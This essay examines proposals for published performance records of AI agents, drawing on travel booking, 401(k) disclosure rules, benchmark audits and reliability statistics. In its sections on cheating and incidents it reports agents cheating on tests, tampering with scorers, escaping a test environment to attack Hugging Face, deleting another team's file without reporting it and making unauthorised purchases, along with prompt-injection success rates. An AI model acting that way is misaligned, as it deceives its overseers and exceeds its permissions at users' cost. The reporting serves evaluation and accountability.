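# Published performance records for AI agents: trust, negligence and informed consent

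## The proposal to publish how AI agents perform

An AI agent, or agentic AI, is an AI system that plans and carries out actions over several steps with little human supervision. Booking travel is a typical use. A person in Chicago who has to be in New York on Tuesday gives the agent a date, a budget and a payment card. The agent chooses and pays for a flight, orders a car to the airport and finds another seat if the airline cancels. Before handing over the card, that person would want to know how often the agent's customers miss their flights, how much they overpay, what the agent does when a connection falls through, and who bears the loss if it buys the wrong ticket.

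Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) proposed in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* that developers test their agents on matters like these and publish the results. A performance record, which they call a "track record", is a set of published figures on how often a given version of an agent succeeded, failed or caused harm on stated tasks.

By late 2026 the traveller in the example could be a real customer. In September Booking.com introduced Lola, an agent that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants (Dent, *Lola Is Booking.com's New AI Travel Agent*, 2026). Some sellers object to such agents. In November United Airlines banned AI agents from booking flights for travellers, saying they pose security risks and could violate federal rules (CBS News, *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*). The ban also covers servicing tickets, and Schlappig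 noted in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (2026) that its broad wording could include tools that search for seats bookable with air miles.

### Advice, delegation and the four parties

A chatbot may influence many people, but its effects, as Clatterbuck and colleagues put it, "are largely filtered through human agents." A traveller who notices that a suggested itinerary leaves 25 minutes to change planes in Philadelphia can book something else. An AI agent that books the trip itself removes that check or delays it until after the traveller has paid. Users can therefore judge a chatbot's advice one piece at a time, but they have to judge an agent beforehand by how it usually behaves, which a performance record would show them.

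According to Realtid's *AI ska boka om ditt flyg* (2026), a Swedish news report on a new survey, most travellers are glad to let AI search for cheap tickets but want to decide for themselves when it is time to pay, and Europeans are markedly more sceptical than people elsewhere. Andrew Jordan, the technology chief of the booking-software company Travelport, similarly told Mills (2026), in *Seeking Value*, that when people commit money, "that trust bar just suddenly raises quite significantly." Jordan was speaking in a series presented by Cognizant, which works with Travelport on its software, so this is an industry view, though not an obviously self-serving one.

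Four parties have a stake in what an agent does. The developer builds the agent, and the deployer, which may be a different company, offers it as a service. The user delegates a task to it. A third party is anyone else the agent affects, such as a person who receives an abusive e-mail that the agent wrote in the user's name.

Clatterbuck and colleagues recount two chatbot disputes that show why the developer and the deployer need separate names. In the first, a user manipulated a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into offering a new car for $1. Fullpath, the chatbot's developer, accepted responsibility for the flaw, and the dealership did not have to honour the offer. In the second, Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a bereavement refund that the airline's policy did not allow, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline, as the deployer, to the promise.

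In their general argument, though, the three authors discuss the AI, its user, its developer and society, and don't treat the deployer as a separate party. This matters for performance records because a travel company that runs an agent on another firm's model may well know which customers missed their flights when the model's developer does not.

### Three promises

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published the proposal in September 2024. OpenAI, which develops AI agents, funded the work through a grant for research into agentic AI. The work consists of three papers: one on users, one on developers, and one on whether an agent can learn a particular user's attitude to risk. The second paper's closing list recommends that developers publish performance records, spell out who is responsible for what, and limit the risks that agents may take.

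In that list Clatterbuck and colleagues give three reasons for publishing. It "builds trust", it "avoids problems of negligence", and it "allows users to make informed decisions" about the risks they run. The arguments behind these phrases lie scattered through the paper, and each phrase makes a claim that could be true or false whatever becomes of the others:

1. People who can see how an agent has performed will trust it more, and with good reason.
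2. A developer that tests its agent and publishes the results has taken the care that it owes to others, so nobody can fairly accuse it of negligence.
3. A user who has the record can understand the risks of an agent, compare it with the alternatives, and choose how much risk to accept.

A record that no user opened might still help to show that the developer had been careful. A record full of failures might inform users well and lower their trust in the agent, which would be a good result if the agent deserved less trust. A user's informed choice does not amount to consent from other people the agent affects, such as the recipient of an e-mail it sends.

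The second claim also has a gap. The paper treats negligence as exposing others to a risk that one is unaware of but perhaps should have been aware of, and says developers must test extensively before release to avoid it. It brings up publication a few sentences later for a different reason, which is that users need it to choose among agents. A developer could therefore do all the required testing without publishing the results.

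### The menu of travel agents

The paper's worked example is a set of AI travel assistants that buy flights and book cars. The assistants differ in their attitude to risk, which is how much weight they give to possible losses against possible gains when the outcome is uncertain. The paper illustrates this difference with two characters, Pat and Matt, who hate waiting at the gate equally and hate missing flights equally. Because their attitudes to risk differ, Pat arrives at the airport three hours early and Matt arrives one hour early.

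The standard theory of rational choice leaves no room for this difference unless it changes what the two of them value. It ranks actions by expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ p(Sᵢ) · u(A|Sᵢ)

Here p(Sᵢ) is the probability of a given state of the world, and u(A|Sᵢ) is the value of doing A in that state. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two bets on a fair coin. The first wins 10 on heads and loses 1 on tails. The second wins 1,000,010 on heads and loses 1,000,001 on tails. Both have an expected utility of 4.5, but hardly anyone would consider them equivalent. Most people are at least moderately risk-averse, so they will accept a lower average outcome to avoid the worst ones. An agent that acts for them also has to weigh the average outcome against the risk, and users have reason to ask how it does so.

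In the example, the developer first builds several assistants, each with a fixed attitude to risk. The paper suggests one that is very risk-averse, one that is less so, and one that is risk-neutral. The user then chooses which one to employ. This arrangement falls between the extremes of the seven listed in the paper, which range from an agent that completely copies its user's attitude to a single product with one attitude for everybody.

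The developer then tests the assistants in simulated scenarios or with trial users, and records how each performs on the same measures. The three proposed measures are the percentage of flights missed, the average time spent in airports, and the distribution of expenses (for example, 20% of users paid more than the listed price for a ticket). Finally, the developer publishes the figures so users can compare the assistants and pick one.

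Users need published records to weigh the two assistants' missed flights against their waiting times. Suppose the cautious assistant's customers miss 1% of their flights and spend three hours in the airport per trip, while the risk-neutral assistant's customers miss 5% and spend one hour. The cautious assistant's customers then spend two more hours per trip to lower their risk of missing a flight by four percentage points, which is 50 hours for each missed flight avoided (2 ÷ 0.04). On average, the cautious assistant is better only for travellers who would wait more than 50 hours to avoid one missed flight. A risk-averse traveller with a somewhat lower limit might also reasonably choose it.

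The proposal reports expenses as a distribution, which is right because a user wants to know about the occasional ruinously expensive ticket as well as the usual price. It reports airport time only as an average, and an average of two hours could mean two hours on every trip, or one hour on nine trips and eleven hours on the tenth. None of the three measures would record a leaked card number, although security is one of the reasons United gave for its ban. The proposal gives the three as examples of "key metrics", not as a complete list.

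They would also not have developers offer some assistants at all. Their example is a financial agent so risk-seeking that it puts all of a client's money into lottery tickets or fashionable cryptocurrency. A complete and accurate record of that agent's results would not settle whether a developer should offer it.

### The model: disclosure in 401(k) plans

The authors take the form of the record from American retirement saving. A 401(k) plan is a retirement account that a worker holds through an employer. Typically the plan's managers select a range of investments and the worker decides how to divide the money among them, so that, as with the travel assistants, experts set the options and somebody with less knowledge chooses. To show how plainly one can present such a choice, Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a table by the brokerage firm Charles Schwab, which gives the hypothetical performance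 of three model portfolios from 1970 to 2014:

| | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in stocks | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Growth of $10,000 | $389,519 | $676,126 | $892,028 |
| Annualised return | 8.1% | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| Annualised volatility | 9.1% | 15.6% | 20.5% |
| Maximum loss | −14.0% | −32.3% | −44.4% |

A reader who has never heard of volatility can still see how much more a higher-return investment can lose in a bad period. The proposal is meant to do roughly the same for AI agents.

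Federal law requires disclosure of this general kind for retirement plans, through a rule based on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974. The rule was published in October 2010 (Department of Labor, 2012), and plans that run on the calendar year had to send out their first annual disclosures by the end of August 2012. The rule covered an estimated 72 million people with nearly $3 trillion in their accounts, according to the Department of Labor's *Final Rule to Improve Transparency of Fees and Expenses to Workers* (2012).

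eCFR's *Fiduciary requirements for disclosure in participant-directed individual account plans*, as in force in July 2026, requires a plan's administrator to give savers certain facts before they first direct their investments and at least annually after that. For every option without a fixed return, the administrator must show the average annual return over 1, 5 and 10 years alongside the return of a broad market index over the same periods, and warn that past performance does not necessarily indicate future performance. A company connected with the investment may not run the index unless the index is widely recognised and used. The administrator must present all this in a chart or similar format that makes the options easy to compare, in language the average participant can understand. The stated purpose is to give savers enough information "to make informed decisions", which is nearly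 the wording of the third promise.

The parallel with AI agents is good but incomplete. A regulator prescribes how funds calculate their returns, whereas the developer in the travel example designs its own tests and picks its own measures. The authors suggest elsewhere that developers commit to third-party audits. They also name no benchmark for travel assistants. An obvious candidate would be the same figures for people who book their own trips.

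The 401(k) rule adds to plan managers' existing duty to act prudently and solely in the savers' interest. Under the eCFR text, disclosure does not relieve them of the duty to select and monitor the investments with care. In the law that serves as the proposal's model, then, publishing the figures does not replace choosing decent options. The benefit that the Department of Labor singled out was time saved in collecting and comparing fee information, nearly 54 million hours in 2012. That number does not show whether savers used the information when they chose investments.

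### Limits that the authors accept

Clatterbuck and colleagues concede that information will be "scanty" when agents first come out, and they treat long-run records as a goal. The 401(k) rule has the same problem with young funds, so it accepts returns over the life of the fund if that is shorter than the standard period. But a fund can follow one strategy for ten years, while a developer may replace an agent within months and have to start a new record.

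Records are also much better suited to off-the-shelf tools, whose risk attitudes the developer sets in advance, than to proxy agents, which learn to take risks as their own user would. If a developer fits a separate proxy agent to each of 10,000 travellers, the overall rate of missed flights combines results from users with different attitudes to risk, so it reveals little about the agent that the next customer will get. The paper says that predictability for a proxy agent has to come from users' knowledge of themselves and from how closely the agent fits them.

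This limits the proposal less than it might, because the third paper already casts doubt on proxy agents. People's choices between hypothetical gambles are a poor guide to what they actually do, and their attitudes to risk change with context. In their short summary of the work, Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that sorting users into ready-made risk classes may work better than learning each person's attitude from data.

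The remaining limit is the law. The authors write that they "will not pronounce on the legal dimensions of agentic AIs", and they expect a patchwork of judgments for some time. They argue mainly about moral duty, partly because it is their field and partly because they think legal blame will often follow moral blame. Their own discussion of a fatal crash in 2018 shows that it does not always do so. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, and the head of the federal safety board criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture", but only the test driver was charged. The second promise is therefore primarily a moral claim, and a developer that tests and publishes might do everything the authors ask and still lose in court.

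## What counts as a performance record, and what developers publish

The 2024 proposal names three measures for a travel agent (missed flights, airport time and expenses) and leaves the rest of the record open. A bare failure rate would tell a user very little, since an agent that "fails 1.5% of the time" might be picking the wrong seat or emptying bank accounts. A usable record would look more like this invented one:

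> From July to September 2026, version 3.2 of the agent attempted 40,000 bookings for paying customers. In 600 cases (1.5%) the customer got no ticket or the wrong one. In 45 of those cases the customer lost more than $500. An outside accounting firm counted the failures from refund claims and airline data.

Those four sentences contain seven facts, and a record that leaves one out is hard to interpret:

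1. which version of the agent did the work
2. what tasks it attempted
3. how many times it attempted them
4. what counted as a failure
5. how much harm the failures did
6. what period the figures cover
7. who did the counting

The version has to identify the whole agent, not just the underlying model. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that safety-critical behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as its model. Nearly all the agents they studied run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so two travel-booking agents could share a model and still fail at quite different rates.

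The definition of failure can change the figures just as much. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of every run by 22 models on 23 hacking tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average. But 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution, and without those the average fell to 26.1%. Either number could appear in a table as the "success rate". The measured tendency to cheat also dropped from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure.

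### Benchmark scores, system cards, incident reports and warnings

Developers and researchers already publish several things that resemble a performance record. A benchmark score, such as the 41.5% above, is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model passes. It usually comes with a model version, a task list and a rule for success. But a test-maker chose the tasks, and a failed task harms nobody, so the score doesn't show how severe the harm from a failure could be.

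A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks, published when the model is released. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Much of it concerns whether they could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, attack computer networks or speed up AI research, and what safeguards OpenAI uses. That information doesn't help a traveller decide whether to give an agent a payment card. A system card may also contain test results that would belong in a performance record.

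An incident report describes a particular event. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its agents had carried it out. A report like this can explain how a failure happened in far more detail than a table of rates, but it can't show how often such failures happen unless it also gives the number of runs that went normally.

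A general warning contains the least information. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT "can make mistakes", which would be true whether it erred once in ten tasks or once in ten thousand.

### What the AI Agent Index found

In February 2026, Staufer and colleagues published a survey of what developers had made public about 30 widely used agents. They started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that the public could use without programming skills and that could do most of a task by themselves. For each agent they filled in 45 fields, from its legal owner to its safety tests, for a total of 1,350 entries.

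Seven authors annotated the agents. Each took certain categories of fields across all the agents, so that one person applied the same standard throughout, and at least one other annotator reviewed every entry. They used only public information and didn't test the agents' behaviour. The companies then had four weeks to send corrections. About 23% responded, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

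Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. The annotators found no public information for 135 of them (56%). Information was missing most often for business platforms (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat products (44%). Only Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had information in all eight fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in one.

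Only four agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One of the paper's case studies gives the number of agent-specific system cards as two.) For 25 of the 30 agents, developers disclosed no internal safety results.

Even these figures probably overstate how many performance records exist, because an entry counts as filled when there is any relevant public information. The filled entries average 14 words. HubSpot, for example, has disclosed that a firm called PacketLabs tried to break into its Breeze agents, without giving the method or the results.

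Browser agents matter most to the traveller because they are the main products advertised for filling in forms, ordering and booking. One of them, Perplexity's Comet, operates at the highest level of autonomy in the Index, and the annotators found no safety evaluation, third-party testing or benchmark result for it. The Index covers only agents and documents that appeared by the end of 2025.

Some developers may not have good figures to publish. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build agents for users. The developers used controls such as human approval and limits on what an agent may do, but they lacked reliable ways to tell whether the controls worked. One developer did have a firm threshold for an IT agent, and said that below 80% it was "actively harming your system". Other firms may measure more or less than IBM does.

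### The nearest things to a record in 2026

The best published figures come from tests. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Faisal describes a case in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

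The test has 25 scenarios set in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Gray Swan takes the share of runs in which the agent cheated and averages it over the scenarios. Twenty models have results, including these:

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
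| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The tracker has most of the seven facts. It gives the model, the kind of task, what counts as a failure and who did the counting, and Faisal reports an error range for at least one score (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5). But the headline rate doesn't distinguish a trivial shortcut from a deleted file. It also measures models in Gray Swan's test environments, which may differ a good deal from the products companies build on those models.

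Gray Swan funds its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A reader who sees OpenAI at the top of the table would want to know this, though it is not evidence that the scores are wrong.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has published figures on how often AI models cheat in its cybersecurity tests. It counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the task's scope or does something the rules forbid. The Chinese technology reporter 茄子 (2026) writes in *最新安全评估报告* that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%) and GPT-5.5 in 54 (11.4%). Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models, at 7.8%. UK AISI describes the rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor that counted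 the attempts can miss some.

The usual measure for browser agents is the success rate of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or e-mail for the agent to read and obey. When Anthropic began a trial of its browser agent Claude for Chrome in August 2025, it reported that such attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new defences and 11.2% with them, across 123 test cases. Both the agent and the defences have changed since, so these figures are useful mainly as an example of what developers publish. In Gray Swan's tracker, which also covers prompt injection, Google's newest models were among the strongest, while attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded in 94.3% of cases, apparently with up to 15 attempts allowed.

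Less information is available about agents used inside AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, examined agents used within Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This was a pilot assessment of the risk that such agents might act against their developers' intentions, not a count of their failures.

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 incidents involving its own agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents" (October 2026). The cases that attracted most attention involved agents OpenAI was running itself, in tests or internal work, rather than agents acting for customers. Few companies have disclosed anything comparable, and these disclosures are a real contribution. However, readers can't calculate an incident rate from them without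 knowing how many tasks OpenAI's agents carried out over the same period and how thoroughly the company searched for misbehaviour.

The traveller's question is about how agents perform in customers' use, and the most detailed public collection of evidence on that comes from complaints. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 user-reported incidents from public posts on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. An AI classifier sorted the incidents by type and rated their harm as negligible in 40.7% of cases, minor in 38.1%, significant in 17.1% and severe (irreversible or critical) in 3.4%, or 121 incidents.

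Unlike Gray Swan's headline rate, the site has a severity scale based on what happened to users. But nobody has verified the reports, people post about some failures more readily than others, and the collection doesn't include tasks that went well. Developers and deployers could supply the number of tasks that went well, since they can count the tasks customers give their agents.

### Who checks the figures

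Developers produce most of the public data on the safety of their own models. In autumn 2026, two of them began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR would have "employee-like access". The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators station in large banks.

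METR publishes its own findings. Under the terms quoted in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was removed.

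METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much a developer can still withhold. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, a much broader right than the one in its October announcement. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but must rely on METR's judgment of what it implies.

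OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication. The projects are short and specific. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months studying whether models try to subvert human control.

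OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but also thought the agreements fell short of Altman's promise.

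In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Apollo had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Such a right is useful even when the developer controls access, because outsiders can at least learn how narrow the check was.

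Evaluators have their own ties to the industry. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its revenue in 2025, and donations from OpenAI employees another 6%. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations. The policy follows a standard written by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that this standard has large gaps, because its employment check misses recent jobs and pending job offers, and because it can't stop an evaluator from going easy on a company in the hope of being invited back. Transluce's disclosure is more candid than most, but even full disclosure by every evaluator wouldn't prevent this kind of leniency.

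The larger difficulty for performance records is that the evaluators have been asked to study whether advanced models might deceive or escape their developers. Nobody has announced a similar arrangement for checking how often customers' agents buy the wrong ticket. Even for the gravest risks, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. An ordinary failure rate would be much easier to audit, once a developer had published one.

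### What the law requires developers to publish

The European Union's AI Act contains the closest legal counterpart to a performance record. Articles 13 and 15 require the provider of a "high-risk" system to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the accompanying instructions. The instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, but an agent that books holidays would normally fall outside the category.

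The instructions are primarily for the deployer, but the Act also requires providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems to enter them in a public EU database. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

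California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. Before releasing a new one, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and how much outside evaluators took part. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details but must describe the kind of information they removed and why.

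SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request, but the office is due to publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow SB 53 more closely, takes effect on January 1, 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The 600 botched bookings in the invented record would not count as a critical safety incident in either state.

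## What a performance record can and cannot show

Suppose a developer did publish how often its agent gets ordinary bookings wrong. To see how much a customer would learn from the figures, imagine a booking agent that has made 3,000 bookings for paying customers without one unauthorised purchase, meaning a purchase the customer hadn't asked for or approved. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite a real case of this from 2025, in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without getting the user's confirmation.

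### The rule of three

A clean record doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p and each booking is an independent trial, the chance that all n bookings are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the record, set that chance at 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For the booking agent, this bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. An agent that made an unauthorised purchase in one of every 1,000 bookings on average would still have about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 bookings without making one.

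The 0.1% bound applies to each booking, so an office manager who delegates 200 bookings a year could face a yearly chance of up to 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, of at least one unauthorised purchase. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the agent would need about 30,000 bookings with no unauthorised purchase.

Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it as a reminder to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations.

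The 18% is an upper limit rather than a forecast. A common way to get a single estimate is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, which gives a failure rate of 1 in 3,002 and about a 6% chance of a failure in a year. But *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that when no failures have occurred, such estimates depend heavily on the starting assumptions.

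### Errors over many steps

A booking involves many steps, such as reading the request, searching, comparing fares, entering names and paying. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing 20 steps without an error is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives 69 steps as the point at which the same agent's chance of a flawless run falls below one half.

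At 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 20 steps rises to 98%, and it doesn't fall to 50% until the task reaches 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes the general argument that once step accuracy is high, a small improvement greatly lengthens the tasks a model can finish.

Real agents don't follow the formula closely. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant failure rate for each minute a human would need fitted the data on a set of research-engineering tasks, but he later concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the rate probably falls during a task. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), long tasks fail mainly because agents rarely catch or reverse an early error. A falling failure rate is compatible with this, since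 runs that go wrong early drop out and those that remain were mostly going well. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

A longer task can make an agent do worse even on the early steps. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model worked through chains of simple arithmetic, with each step using the previous answer. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs (87%). When the chain had 48 steps, it got the first 24 right in only 573 of 800 (72%). A customer therefore can't predict how an agent will handle a three-week tour by multiplying out its success rate for single flights.

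### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers who run an agent on the same task several times can report two very different numbers: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. A programmer who can discard bad drafts may care about pass@k, but a traveller who uses an agent to book tickets needs pass^k, because a correct booking on the second attempt doesn't cancel a wrong one from the first.

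In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a reservation or processing a refund, and ran each task 20 times. Software then checked whether the agent had left the company's records in the right state. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and got 47.5% of the tasks right all 20 times. For Kimi-K3, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%.

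Claude's drop is smaller than it would be if every attempt at every task had an independent 66.5% chance of success. In that case, the agent would succeed 20 times in a row on only about 0.03% of tasks. Its failures must therefore be concentrated on particular tasks, and it was highly dependable on nearly half the tasks. This helps customers who can find out which group their own tasks belong to.

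*FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test built around financial audits, shows how little a single-attempt score may reveal:

| Model | Passes on one attempt | Passes on all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% |

Kimi and Gemini look equally good on one attempt, but only Gemini had tasks it could do every time. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. *Bank-World* (2026) tests models on 25 banking tasks, with eight attempts at each. In one setting, a Gemini model passed 19 tasks at least once, but none of them every time. An Opus model passed only 17 at least once, but passed six on all eight attempts.

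Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four parts: consistency, robustness (coping with faults and reworded requests), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how often it breaks the rules and how much harm follows). They measured these with 12 metrics on 15 models and two benchmarks, running each task five times. They score the consistency of outcomes by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time.

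They found that over 24 months models had become much more accurate but only slightly more reliable, although the gains were larger in customer service than in general assistance. Many models handled technical faults well but had trouble when someone reworded the request, for instance from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". The newest models they tested date from mid-2026. The audit results above, which include later models, suggest that the gap between succeeding once and succeeding repeatedly has not closed.

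### Where the assumptions fail

The bound of 0.1% holds only if the next booking is like the 3,000 before it, and a software update can make it different. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence about an agent may expire whenever its model, instructions or tools change, so developers should retest whatever the change affects. If the booking agent's developer had replaced the model after 2,400 bookings, the current version would have 600 clean bookings and a bound of 0.5%. At 3,000 bookings a month, an agent needs ten months to reach 30,000, so a developer that updates it every quarter will never have that many bookings from one version.

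A customer's trips may also differ from the ones in the record. Suppose that the 3,000 bookings were made up as follows:

| Type of booking | Clean bookings | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple return flights | 2,400 | 0.125% |
| Trips with several stops | 450 | 0.67% |
| Group travel | 150 | 2% |

For someone who arranges school trips, the 2% is the relevant figure. Drug-safety specialists apply the rule of three to subgroups of patients in the same way, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. An agent's performance can vary greatly between tasks. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 had the best overall score, but it scored 80.7% on retail tasks and only 50.0% on travel and hospitality. GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower overall but reached 68.1% on travel, so it would have been the better choice for a traveller.

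Failures may also affect many customers at once, because they all use the same software. Suppose an airline adds a pre-ticked insurance box to its payment page, and the agent buys insurance for everyone who books that day. If the 3,000 bookings took place over 30 days, and unauthorised purchases happen only in whole-day failures of this kind, the record contains 30 independent trials instead of 3,000. The upper bound is then roughly one bad day in ten, which could mean up to 10% of bookings. Few faults would follow this pattern exactly, but any clustering raises the true bound above 0.1%.

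Shared weaknesses also make a second agent less reliable as a check on the first. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs of agents, in which one hands its work to the other, over 18,000 simulated missions. When the two agents were copies of the same small model, both failed in 90% of the missions in which at least one failed. Two agents that each fail 1% of the time would both fail in 1 of 10,000 cases if their failures were independent, but in about 95 of 10,000 with a 90% overlap.

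Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing a model from a different company didn't reduce it further. The experiment didn't measure failures across separate customers. But nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed share a few underlying models, so a company that spreads its bookings over several brands of agent may reduce its risk less than it expects.

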